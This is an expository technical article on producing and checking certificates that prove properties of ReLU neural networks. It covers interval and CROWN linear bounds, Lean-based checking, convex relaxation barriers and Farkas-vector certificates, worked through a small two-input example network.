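# Checkable certificates for properties of neural networks

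## Properties, counterexamples and certificates

A certificate for a neural network is a piece of data that lets a simple program confirm that the network has some stated property. A separate, much larger program does the search needed to establish the property, and the certificate records enough of that work that nobody has to repeat the search. The idea belongs to formal verification, the part of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that programs do what their designers intended. Its use for neural networks is recent. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that they knew of no verifier that could support a finding of "no errors" with a proof.

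People want such proofs mainly where a network helps control something dangerous, such as an aircraft or a car. No matter how many inputs people test, some remain untested, and the network can go wrong on one of those even if it behaved well in every test.

### Networks and properties

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function to the result. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise; the output layer usually omits it. Once training has fixed the weights and constants, the network is a function f from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. Its only nonlinear steps are the ReLUs, each of which is either active (input positive) or inactive.

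A running example, small enough to work by hand, has two inputs x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = h1 + h2

The hidden layer comes from a worked example in Kwiatkowska and Zhang's survey *When to Trust AI* (2023). At the input (0.5, 0.2), the hidden units take the values 0.7 and 0.3, so y is 1.

The maximum value of y is 2. If both ReLUs are active, the x2 terms cancel and y = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only h1 is active, y = x1 + x2, and if only h2 is active, y = x1 − x2; both are also at most 2. If neither is active, y = 0. The network reaches the maximum at x1 = 1 for every allowed x2, because neither ReLU then has a negative input and y = (1 + x2) + (1 − x2) = 2.

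A property is a statement that for every input in a given set, the network's output lies in an allowed set. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) writes it as "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where the precondition P picks out the inputs and the postcondition Q the allowed outputs. For the small network, P can be "x1 and x2 both lie in [−1, 1]" and Q either "y is at most 3.5" or "y is at most 2.5". The four-case argument above proves both properties, since it shows that y never exceeds 2. But it checks every combination of active and inactive ReLUs, and the number of combinations doubles with each ReLU added, so we want to know how much of this work a checker can avoid. The bound of 2.5 is closer to the true maximum, which leaves less room for shortcuts that overestimate y.

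The property that researchers study most is local robustness. Take an image that a network classifies correctly, and fix a small number ε. The network is locally robust at that image if every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε gets the same class. A classifier gives each class i a score f_i(x) and picks the highest, so if c is the correct class the property amounts to

f_c(x) − f_i(x) > 0 for every other class i and every x within ε of the original.

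The worst case is the input at which the smallest of these differences is lowest. It determines whether the property holds, but finding it is computationally hard.

The properties in ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, depend on what the network's inputs and outputs represent, whereas robustness ignores what the pixels depict. The ACAS Xu network acts as an aircraft controller. It takes five measurements of an encounter between the aircraft and an intruder (distance, angles, speeds) and outputs one of five advisories, which are strong or weak turns to the left or right and "clear of conflict". The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote down nine properties. Cordeiro and colleagues describe Property 3 in words: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network does not output "clear of conflict". Verification tools read "directly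 ahead and moving towards" as a set of intervals on the five measurements.

### Why "no counterexample" needs evidence of its own

A counterexample to a property is an input in the given set whose output is not allowed. A verifier is a program that searches for a counterexample or for a proof that none exists. It usually starts by writing down constraints that describe a counterexample: the input lies in the given set, each unit has the value its weights dictate, and the output is forbidden. If some input satisfies all the constraints, the verdict is SAT, for "satisfiable", and the property fails. If no input does, the verdict is UNSAT and the property holds. (The naming takes some getting used to, since UNSAT is the good news.)

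A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove every property of the kind it handles. Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete, and sometimes return "unknown".

The claim that the small network's output never exceeds 1.9 is false, because the input (1, 0) gives h1 = 1, h2 = 1 and y = 2. Anyone can confirm this by redoing the arithmetic, even if the program that found the input was full of bugs. The claim that y never exceeds 2.5 is true, but no single input shows this, and the input square contains infinitely many points, too many to check one by one. A verifier that prints only "UNSAT" gives its user no calculation to check. Isac and colleagues start from this difference between counterexamples, which anyone can confirm by evaluating the network, and reports that none exists, which typically come with no witness.

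*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules of the field's annual competition. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict and loses 150 for an incorrect one, but the organisers generally do not know the right answer. When two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply an input, and the organisers run the network on it. This rule is sensible given what the tools produce, but it also means that a tool can earn points for a false "holds" if no rival finds a counterexample.

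Running a network on a million points shows how it behaves only at those points. Extending the result to the space between them requires a proven bound on how fast the output can change. An adversarial attack is a more directed test that starts from an input and repeatedly adjusts it to bring the output closer to a violation. A successful attack produces a counterexample, which disproves the property, but a counterexample may still exist when an attack fails.

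Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built networks on which that conclusion is false. They trained 26 small networks, with between 10 and 75 input numbers, to misclassify ten chosen inputs each while resisting attack elsewhere. They then attacked the networks with 1,000 random restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with a second suite that combines several attack methods. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. In the two networks where they measured this, the counterexamples were on average less than a thousandth of a unit from inputs that the network classified correctly, so an attack had to find a very small region. Because the networks were trained to hide their counterexamples, these figures don't estimate how often attacks miss something in an ordinary network, but they do show that a strong attack can fail to find a counterexample that exists. Three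 verifiers also reported some of these false properties as proved.

### Proof-carrying code

Checkable certificates were used for ordinary programs before they were used for neural networks. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes how an operating system's kernel, its most privileged part, can safely run code from untrusted sources. The kernel publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which memory locations a program may read and write. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the kernel checks the proof before running the program. Necula and Lee called a program supplied with such a proof "proof-carrying code".

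The guarantee does not depend on the stranger's honesty or competence. The check detects tampering with the program or the proof unless the altered program still obeys the policy, in which case the tampering does no harm. The checking algorithm is very simple. For Necula and Lee's packet filters, which are small programs that sort network traffic, checking took between 1 and 3 milliseconds and was done only once, with no safety checks needed while the filter ran. Producing the proofs was the hard part. Necula and Lee automated this for their filters but did not expect a fully automatic method in general.

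The arrangement for neural networks is the same, with a verifier in place of the stranger and a property in place of the policy. The certificate is the data that the verifier produces along with its verdict. The checker is the program that accepts or rejects the certificate by applying fixed rules.

### Proof logs from solvers

The detailed techniques for certificates came from SAT solvers, programs that decide whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Here too, one answer is easier to certify than the other. Baek, Carneiro and Heule (2021) note in *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* that a satisfying assignment is obviously its own certificate, and that the challenge is to certify that a formula is unsatisfiable.

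Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example small enough to follow in full. Four conditions, which logicians call clauses, constrain two variables p and q:

1. p or q
2. p or not q
3. not p or q
4. not p or not q

No assignment satisfies all four clauses, and a two-step log proves it. Step 5 adds the clause "p" and cites clauses 1 and 2. If p were false, clause 1 would force q to be true, which would make clause 2 false, so p must be true. Step 6 adds the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, and cites clauses 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 makes p true, clause 3 then makes q true, and clause 4 fails. The checker follows the citations in order, so it doesn't have to search for which clauses to use.

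Each step adds a clause that must be true whenever the earlier clauses are true. Any assignment that satisfied the original four clauses would therefore also satisfy clause 5, and hence the empty clause, which is impossible. So no assignment satisfies the original four clauses, and the checker can establish this without trying any assignment in full. The same reasoning works for a formula with millions of variables, which has far too many assignments to try.

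Each test in this log is a local check, meaning that it examines only one step and the few facts that step cites. This sense of "local" is unrelated to the one in "local robustness", which refers to inputs near one given input. A proof of Property 3 for the collision-avoidance network can consist entirely of local checks even though it covers a whole region of possible encounters. Conversely, a verifier can establish the robustness of one image by a method that provides no local checks.

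*Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of these logs, much of which concerns whether the solver or the checker searches for the reasons behind each clause. The earliest logs derived every clause from earlier ones, which took a lot of computation both to write and to check. In later formats, including the widely used DRAT, the solver writes down only the new clause and the checker has to find the reasons for it. LRAT, the format in the example, puts the reasons back as citations. This makes the log longer, but checking can now take less time than solving did.

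SAT competitions have also required certificates for unsatisfiable results since 2013, according to Ábrahám's *Proving UNSAT in SMT* (2021). *Proof Generation for CDCL Solvers Using Gauss-Jordan Elimination* (2023) reports that since 2016, main-track entrants have received credit for such a result only if they supply a DRAT proof that passes a standard checker. By contrast, the 2025 rules for network verifiers required evidence only for reported violations. Under the SAT rule, main-track entrants went for years without one useful technique, a way of reasoning about odd and even sums, because it was so hard to log in the required format.

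SMT solvers extend SAT with theories such as arithmetic, which brings them closer to neural network verification, but proofs are handled much less strictly than in SAT solving. SMT proofs interleave logical and arithmetic steps, and Ábrahám observes that the standard input language lets a user request a proof but does not specify its format. Proof formats and checkers exist, but a proof adds assurance to the solver's verdict only if it is checked. *Sundance* (2026), which presents a new SMT solver, reports that proofs are rarely checked in practice and that the tools built on these solvers to verify ordinary programs do not check them.

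### What remains trusted

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, consider it close to infeasible to prove a mature verifier correct, because it is a complex library spanning several platforms. They say that checking the verifier's evidence instead only makes sense if the checker is significantly simpler than the verifier and, as a result, comes with strong guarantees that its own code is correct.

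Even then, some things must be taken on trust. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to prove its claim. It includes the checker, or whatever established the checker's correctness. Philipp also lists the programs that read the input files, the code that prints the verdict, and the human judgement that the formal statement expresses its intended meaning. An error in the printing code can produce a false verdict. In one deliberate test of his system, a version with two exit commands swapped passed verification and then printed "verified" for every certificate it had rejected.

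Some proofs openly include part of their trusted base. *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) describes a mathematical search in which a program kept adding clauses to rule out cases already dealt with. Those clauses do not follow from the formula, so the log marks them as trusted additions, and a reader has to accept them on other grounds.

Rejection is much less informative than acceptance. A sound checker can be as strict as its designer likes, and it may reject a valid certificate because it lacks some rule. Rejection therefore means only that the property remains unproved.

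*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) traces a line from Necula's work through SMT solvers to neural networks. The first proof-producing verifier for neural networks was a version of Marabou, an established tool that Isac and colleagues extended in 2022. A more recent verifier, *PICID* (2025), writes its proofs directly in an SMT format, so an existing SMT proof checker can read them. Proofs about networks use inequalities between real numbers instead of clauses about true and false, and the facts available to cite are the network's weights, the limits on its inputs, and the definition of ReLU. For the small network, a certificate that y is at most 3.5 must derive this bound from "x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1" using only steps of that sort.

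## Checking bounds one layer at a time

The simplest certificate for a neural network lists a lower and an upper bound for every node, meaning each input and each value the network computes from the inputs. In the small network, the nodes are the inputs x1 and x2, the weighted sums z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, the hidden units h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2), and the output y = h1 + h2. Every node except the inputs has parents, which are the earlier nodes the network uses directly to compute it. For example, the parent of h1 is z1, and the parents of y are h1 and h2. To check a node's bounds, a checker reads only those bounds, the parents' bounds, and the connecting weights.

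### Intervals

In the simplest version, the certificate gives each node an interval [l, u], and the checker needs one rule for each type of node.

An affine node is a constant b plus a weighted sum of its parents. It takes its smallest possible value when each parent with a positive weight is at its lower limit and each parent with a negative weight is at its upper limit:

lower limit = b + (sum of w·l over the positive weights w) + (sum of w·u over the negative weights w)

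Swapping l and u gives the upper limit. A ReLU's output never decreases as its input grows, so an input in [l, u] gives an output in [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)].

The checker applies the rule to the intervals listed for the parents, and accepts the node only if its own listed interval contains the result. The listed interval can be wider than necessary. The checker must also confirm that the input intervals contain every input the property covers, and that the output interval lies inside the allowed set.

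In the small network, x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], so z1 lies in [−2, 2]. z2 lies in the same interval, since its lower limit is −1 − 1 = −2 and its upper limit is 1 + 1 = 2. Both hidden units therefore lie in [0, 2], and y lies in [0, 4]. This certifies that y is at most 4, but we wanted to certify that it is at most 3.5. A list that put y in [0, 2] would be true, but the checker would reject it because the rule gives [0, 4].

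If a list passes all these local tests, then every node's value lies in its listed interval for every allowed input. The proof is by induction over the nodes, in an order that puts parents before children, which a feed-forward network always has. The input nodes have values inside their intervals because those intervals contain every allowed input. For any later node, if all the nodes before it have values inside their intervals, then its parents do too, so the result of the rule contains the node's value. The listed interval contains the result of the rule, so it also contains the node's value. This holds for every node, including the output, and for any allowed input, so a finite number of comparisons proves the bounds for infinitely many inputs.

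If a list is false, the test fails at the earliest node whose real value falls outside its interval. The values of that node's parents all lie inside their intervals, so a successful test would have guaranteed that the node's value did too, which means that no combination of wrong bounds can pass every test.

The checker does two multiplications for each weight and two comparisons for each ReLU, which is roughly twice the arithmetic of running the network on a single input. This work grows in proportion to the number of weights, while the proof by cases in the previous section doubles in length with each ReLU added.

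Interval bound propagation produces such lists by applying the same rules from the inputs forward. The checker therefore repeats the producer's entire calculation and could have computed the list itself. Certificates start to save work when the producer has to search for something.

### Linear bounds

In the small network, h1 and h2 cannot both equal 2, because h1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and h2 = 2 requires x2 = −1. Intervals give a bound of 4 because they leave out this dependence on x2 and allow both values at once. A better certificate bounds each node by linear functions of the inputs, so that x2 stays in the formulas and can cancel.

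Affine nodes are already linear, which leaves the ReLUs. If the interval for z lies entirely above zero then h = z, and if it lies entirely below zero then h = 0. These ReLUs are stable, and a linear formula describes them exactly. An unstable ReLU has an interval with l < 0 < u, and its graph bends at zero. The straight line joining the two ends of the graph lies above it:

h ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

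Below the graph there is a whole family of lines. For any slope α between 0 and 1,

h ≥ α·z

because α·z is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

For z in [−2, 2] the upper line is h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding it for the two hidden units gives

y ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1) = (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2

which is at most 3.

| Node | Interval | Linear upper bound | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
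| z1 | [−2, 2] | x1 + x2 | [−2, 2] |
| z2 | [−2, 2] | x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] |
| h1 | [0, 2] | (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| h2 | [0, 2] | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| y | [0, 4] | x1 + 2, so at most 3 | [0, 2] |

Linear bounds therefore certify that y is at most 3.5, which intervals cannot do. Neither method certifies that y is at most 2.5, although this is also true.

The checking is still local. For an affine node, the upper bound combines the upper bounds of parents with positive weights and the lower bounds of parents with negative weights. For a ReLU, the checker also needs the interval for z, so the certificate lists both intervals and linear bounds. The induction works as before, except that it now shows that each value lies between its two linear functions at the given input, rather than in an interval. Finally, the checker maximizes a linear function over the input box by setting each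 input to the top of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the bottom if it is negative.

The extra precision requires more arithmetic. Each bound now has a coefficient for every input, so the work grows with the number of weights multiplied by the number of inputs. For a 28-by-28-pixel image, this takes 784 times as much work as using intervals, but the work is still polynomial in the size of the network.

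### CROWN and its free slopes

CROWN, a widely used method for producing linear bounds, works backwards from the output, as described in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022). It starts with the expression to be bounded, written in terms of the last layer. It replaces each ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of that ReLU's coefficient, then substitutes the weighted sums of the previous layer. It repeats these two steps until only the inputs remain. The calculation for y above applies CROWN to a network with one hidden layer.

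In a deeper network, the lines for each ReLU depend on bounds on its input, and computing those bounds to the same precision takes a separate backward pass. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that a practical network can need millions of these sub-problems. They also show that the earlier methods Fast-Lin and DeepZ gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one, whereas CROWN and a similar method, DeepPoly, let the lower slope vary and so verify more.

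The best lower slope α depends on the property being checked. Suppose we want a lower bound on y in the small network, and use the same α for both hidden units. Then y ≥ α·z1 + α·z2 = 2α·x1, which is never less than −2α. The best choice is α = 0, which gives the true minimum of 0. For y − x1, the lower bound is instead (2α − 1)·x1. Both α = 0 and α = 1 then give −1, while α = 1/2 gives the true minimum of 0.

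α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically. It treats the final bound as a function of all the slopes and improves it by gradient ascent, repeatedly nudging each slope in the direction that raises the bound. The search can stop early or settle on mediocre slopes without endangering the result, because, as Ferrari and colleagues note, the bound is sound for every α between 0 and 1. Poor slopes produce a true statement that may be too weak to prove the property. A slope outside the range would be dangerous (with α = 1.5 the lower line is wrong for every positive z), so the checker compares each slope with 0 and 1.

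Here the certificate does save work, because finding the slopes may take many passes through the network, while checking them takes one calculation with the slopes fixed. The search can also run on whatever hardware and software is fastest, since the check doesn't rely on the search being correct.

α,β-CROWN, the latest tool in this line, combines optimised linear bounds with case splits, which divide a problem according to whether a ReLU is active. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took first place.

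### TorchLean

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) carries out these checks in Lean, a proof assistant. People use Lean to state theorems, including theorems about programs, and a small program called the kernel checks the proofs.

TorchLean represents a network as a numbered list of nodes, each with an operation, a shape, and parents that have smaller numbers. An outside verifier writes a file that gives, for each node, an interval, the coefficients of the linear bounds, and the slopes α. It may also mark a ReLU as active or inactive. The Lean program goes through the nodes in order:

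1. It confirms that the node exists in the network, that its shape is right, and that it has already processed the parents.
2. It recomputes the node's bounds from those of its parents and compares them with the bounds in the file, after rounding both to a common grid of numbers. It accepts an "inactive" mark only if the input's upper limit is at most zero, and an "active" mark only if the lower limit is at least zero.
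3. After the last node, it tests whether the output bounds imply the property.

If any test fails, the property remains unverified.

The induction from the start of this section is a theorem in TorchLean. It applies to networks whose nodes are in a suitable order and use only supported operations. If the node values follow the evaluation rule, the intervals follow the interval rule, and the inputs lie in their intervals, then every node's value lies in its interval. A companion theorem proves the same result for the programs that TorchLean uses to evaluate a network and compute its intervals. The first theorem alone would be of little use if those programs didn't follow the rules it assumes.

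Both theorems concern intervals. For linear bounds, George and colleagues state that the upper and lower lines are valid for a single ReLU if α is between 0 and 1 and the marks agree with the intervals. They say the proofs for CROWN cover a subset of its operations.

Several parts of the process stay outside Lean. The optimiser that chooses the slopes doesn't need to be trusted, because Lean recomputes what follows from them. The Python script that converts the network and the property from the competition's file formats does need to be trusted, since a faulty conversion would have Lean check the wrong network. In the main benchmark, the checker used 64-bit floating-point numbers. Lean's kernel cannot reason about operations on these numbers, so an accepted result there depends on the machine's arithmetic as well as on the theorems.

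The benchmark had 30 instances from MNIST-FC, a set of properties of fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits. Interval propagation in Lean proved none of them. CROWN in Lean proved 6 in 22.6 seconds. Importing optimised slopes cut the time to 14.2 seconds, but the number proved stayed at 6. An external α-CROWN program proved 13, but George and colleagues count such results as checked only after the Lean program has replayed them. They suggest that proving more instances would take tighter bounds on the intermediate nodes or case splits, as well as better slopes.

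A second experiment used a classifier for 8-by-8-pixel digits with 64 inputs and 10 outputs. The classifier was right on 349 of 360 test images, and the checker confirmed robustness for 318 when each input could change by up to 0.02. Each check took 0.032 milliseconds on average. The experiment shows that the checking process works and is quick, but the classifier is purely linear, so it doesn't test the process on ReLUs, which are the hard part of the problem. TorchLean also includes GPT-style language models as examples of training and running a network, but the robustness results are for the digit classifiers.

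### What separate treatment loses

The results on MNIST-FC are consistent with a general objection to local rules, which is that each rule describes one neuron at a time and so loses the links between neurons. Linear bounds keep some of these links, which is why x2 cancels in the small network, but they still bound h1 and h2 separately.

To see how much this costs, it helps to think in terms of relaxations. A relaxation is an easier problem that allows every real behaviour of the network and some impossible ones. For an unstable ReLU, the tightest convex relaxation that involves only z and h is a triangle, bounded by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the upper line. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Optimisation over convex sets is much easier than over the bent graph of a ReLU.)

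At the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, the small network has z1 = z2 = 1, and the triangle allows each hidden unit to be anything from 1 to 1.5. If both are 1.5, then y = 3. The real network gives y = 2 at this input, but the relaxation allows both units to be 1.5 because it applies a separate triangle to each neuron. No proof that uses only the triangles can therefore give a bound below 3, however good the optimiser. The simple calculation with z/2 + 1 already gave a bound of 3.

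Salman and colleagues showed that a large family of verifiers has a limit of this kind, which they call the convex relaxation barrier. The family includes every method that replaces each layer of ReLUs with a convex relaxation of that layer alone, so none of these methods can give a tighter bound than using the triangles and solving the resulting problem exactly. Some verifiers instead solve a dual problem, whose unknowns are multipliers attached to the constraints. (Farkas vectors, the subject of the next section, are multipliers of this sort.) Salman and colleagues proved that even the dual of the original problem, with the real ReLUs still in it, gives exactly the same bound as the triangles.

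Salman and colleagues tested how close existing verifiers were to this theoretical limit, which might not matter much if they were still far below it. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the triangle problem exactly for networks trained on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, measuring how far each input could move before the classification might change. The exact solution raised the proven distance only slightly above the one from an earlier, faster method. Attacks succeeded at distances consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the proven ones.

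Some or all of this gap may exist because the attack missed closer counterexamples. But the paper also compared the methods on the share of test images with a counterexample within a fixed distance, and for that measure it had some exact answers from a complete verifier. The triangles didn't come significantly closer to those either. So at least part of the gap comes from the relaxation, and a better optimiser within the same family would gain little.

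### Ways past the barrier

One response is to find a tighter relaxation of the single neuron. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents one that is stronger than the triangle, and reports verifying substantially more properties without considering neurons jointly. In the small network, we can find a tighter bound by describing h1 in terms of x1 and x2 individually, not only their sum. Since x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least −1, both x1 + x2 and 0 are at most 1 + x2, so h1 ≤ 1 + x2. Similarly, h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding these bounds gives y ≤ 2, which is exact.

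Ferrari and colleagues use multi-neuron constraints, which limit several neurons together. The small network has a good one. Because ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2,

h1 + h2 = (z1 + z2)/2 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2

Here |z1| + |z2| is twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|, so it never exceeds 2. Hence h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 1, which is at most 2. Bounding the neurons separately gave a constant of 2 instead of 1, so this joint constraint is tighter by exactly 1.

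Their method attaches a multiplier to each joint constraint and tunes the multipliers by gradient ascent. Any non-negative value gives a sound bound, so tuning the multipliers, like tuning the slopes α, does not affect soundness. Combined with case splits, the method improved certified accuracy (the share of test images that a verifier can prove both correct and robust) by as much as 28% on challenging networks. A checker needs an extra kind of rule to confirm each joint constraint, because it has to read several neurons and their common inputs together.

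*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that joint constraints are also incomplete, no matter how many resources the verifier uses, and calls this limit a universal convex barrier. The verifier can regain completeness by rewriting the network into an equivalent one, or by dividing the input region into pieces and bounding each separately.

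Extra constraints can also come from cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that exclude impossible behaviours from the relaxation without excluding any counterexample. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) derives them from the verifier's search. If the verifier has proved the property for all inputs at which two particular ReLUs are both inactive, any counterexample must make at least one of them active. If a1 and a2 equal 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one, this becomes a1 + a2 ≥ 1, which the verifier can use throughout the rest of the search. An earlier approach took its cutting planes from a general-purpose optimisation program, which often returned none in time for large networks. The new method worked on image-classification benchmarks that the earlier one could not handle.

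In the small network, the earlier proof by cases shows that h1 must be active in any counterexample to "y is at most 2.5", which gives the cutting plane a1 ≥ 1. A certificate that uses such a cutting plane must include the proof of the case it came from, because a checker that looks only at a node and its parents cannot confirm the cutting plane.

### Training networks to be easy to bound

All of these methods treat the network as fixed, but the certified bound depends on the weights, so training can improve it along with accuracy. The training program computes the bound for each example and adjusts the weights so that the correct class scores highest even in the relaxed problem. Intervals suit this well despite their looseness, because training needs bounds for a great many examples and computing intervals takes little more computation than running the network.

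Training of this kind can change how hard a network is to verify. Salman and colleagues cite an exact verifier that was fast on networks trained with a relaxation-based bound and much slower on ordinarily trained networks. Unstable ReLUs cause much of this difference. Ferrari and colleagues observe that case splits work well when a network has few unstable ReLUs, but are less effective on larger networks and on networks not trained for certification.

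The drawback is that the network becomes less flexible. If we added a constant of 2 to both z1 and z2 in the small network, neither ReLU could have a negative input. Every linear bound would be exact, but the network would compute 2·x1 + 4, a linear function. A network is linear on any region where all its ReLUs are stable. This may be tolerable for local robustness, since the network only needs to be nearly linear close to each image and can still be nonlinear between images. Even so, Salman and colleagues note that one method of training networks for fast verification somewhat reduced their performance.

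The certificate doesn't depend on how the network was trained. The checker applies the same rules to the final weights whatever the training method, so a mistake in the training program may make a proof harder to find but cannot make the checker accept a false one.

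## Certificates from linear programming and semidefinite duality

CROWN and its relatives work through a network layer by layer and use one upper and one lower line for each ReLU. Linear programming, the optimisation of a linear function under linear constraints, instead handles the limits on the inputs, the weighted sums, the triangle around each ReLU and the forbidden output all at once. If this relaxation has no solution, the property holds, because any violation by the real network would be a solution. The certificate is then a list of multipliers, one for each constraint.

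### Multipliers that add up to a contradiction

In the small network, an input at which y is 3.5 or more would have to satisfy all of these:

- h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1
- h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1
- x1 ≤ 1
- h1 + h2 ≥ 3.5

Adding the two ReLU lines gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2, and adding x1 ≤ 1 turns this into y ≤ 3, which contradicts y ≥ 3.5. Every multiplier here is 1. In general the multipliers differ, and a constraint the proof doesn't use gets a multiplier of zero. An inequality's multiplier cannot be negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality, but an equation's multiplier can be.

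Isac and colleagues put the constraints into a uniform shape. V is the list of all variables, each row of a matrix A holds the coefficients of one equation, and the lists l and u hold the variables' lower and upper limits. An inequality becomes an equation with one extra variable that takes up the difference. The Farkas lemma, in the form they use, says that exactly one of the following is true:

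1. Some V satisfies A·V = 0 and l ≤ V ≤ u.
2. There is a list of multipliers w for which w·A·V is negative for every V between l and u.

The list w is a Farkas vector. A checker relies only on the easy half of the lemma, that the two cases exclude each other. Suppose w is a Farkas vector and some V satisfies all the constraints. Then w·A·V is negative because V lies between the limits, but it is also zero because A·V = 0. This is a contradiction, so no such V exists.

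The condition on w covers infinitely many V, but the checker can test it with one calculation. It multiplies w by A to get a single row of coefficients, then finds the largest value of the linear expression with those coefficients by setting each variable to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if its coefficient is negative. It then compares this value with zero.

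For the small network, the equations are

- h1 − x1/2 − x2/2 − s1 = 0
- h2 − x1/2 + x2/2 − s2 = 0
- h1 + h2 − y = 0

with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1], h1 and h2 in [0, 2], the extra variables s1 and s2 in [0, 1], and y in [3.5, 4]. The multipliers w = (−1, −1, 1) combine them into x1 + s1 + s2 − y. Its largest value is 1 + 1 + 1 − 3.5 = −0.5, so the checker accepts.

The other half of the lemma is that a Farkas vector exists whenever the constraints have no solution. Isac and colleagues prove this with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. Simplex adds multiples of equations to one another, and it reports failure only when the limits imply that some variable's lower limit exceeds its upper one. Every equation it derives is a weighted sum of the original ones, so recording the weights gives the vector. Solvers also tighten limits during the search, often thousands of times.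 To keep the record short, Isac and colleagues store two vectors per variable, one for deriving its current lower limit from the original limits and one for deriving its current upper limit. When a variable's lower limit exceeds its upper one, the difference between its two vectors is the Farkas vector. Marabou produces its certificates this way.

Finding w requires an optimiser to work out which constraints conflict and in what proportions, since changing one multiplier changes the coefficient of every variable in its equation. Checking w takes one pass over the non-zero entries of A. Since A contains each weight of the network once, the check takes about as much computation as running the network on a single input. Isac and colleagues add that the check needs no division, which makes it more numerically stable.

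The same constraints cannot rule out y ≥ 2.5, because the relaxed point from the previous section satisfies every equation and every limit. At that point, x1 = 1, x2 = 0, h1 = h2 = 1.5, s1 = s2 = 1 and y = 3. For any list of multipliers w, w·A·V is zero there, so its largest value is at least zero and the checker rejects w.

### True bounds from unfinished optimisation

Multipliers can also prove a bound directly, without assuming a violation first. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, sets out what such a certificate contains. Write the constraints as inequalities, A·v ≤ b, and the claim as g·v ≤ β. The certificate is a list λ of non-negative multipliers with λ·A = g and λ·b ≤ β. The proof is one line: for any v that satisfies the constraints,

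g·v = λ·A·v ≤ λ·b ≤ β

In the small network, adding the two ReLU lines and x1 ≤ 1, each with a multiplier of 1, proves h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

Finding the λ that makes λ·b smallest is itself a linear program, called the dual. The original problem, called the primal, is to find the relaxed behaviour with the largest y. By the line above, λ·b for any λ allowed in the dual is an upper limit on y for every relaxed behaviour. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the smallest λ·b equals the largest y if the primal has a finite optimum. In the small network, both are 3.

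If an optimiser stops early on the primal problem, its value may not be a valid upper bound. For example, it might stop at x1 = x2 = 0 and h1 = h2 = 0.75, where y = 1.5, but the real network reaches 2. An optimiser working on the dual can stop at any λ that meets the conditions and still give a valid upper bound, though it may be weaker than the best possible dual bound.

With limits on every variable, even multipliers that don't cancel properly do no harm. Suppose a careless optimiser returns w = (−0.9, −1, 1) for the equations above. Now h1 and x2 remain in the combined row, which is

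0.1·h1 + 0.95·x1 − 0.05·x2 + 0.9·s1 + s2 − y

Its largest value is 0.2 + 0.95 + 0.05 + 0.9 + 1 − 3.5 = −0.4. The leftover terms raise this value by 0.1, but it is still negative, so the contradiction holds. If the multipliers were bad enough to remove the contradiction, the checker would reject a true property, but no multipliers can make it accept a false one.

### Exact arithmetic and short certificates

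These arguments assume that the checker's arithmetic is correct. If the checker rounds, it might compute a largest value of exactly zero as slightly negative. Gokavarapu's *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (2025), where PWL means piecewise linear, avoids this by using rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers), which can be added and multiplied exactly. For constraints A·v ≤ b, the checker rejects a Farkas vector λ if any multiplier is negative, if λ·A is not exactly zero, or if λ·b is not negative. Gokavarapu says the underlying mathematics is standard and proposes that verifiers export each step as a list of fractions.

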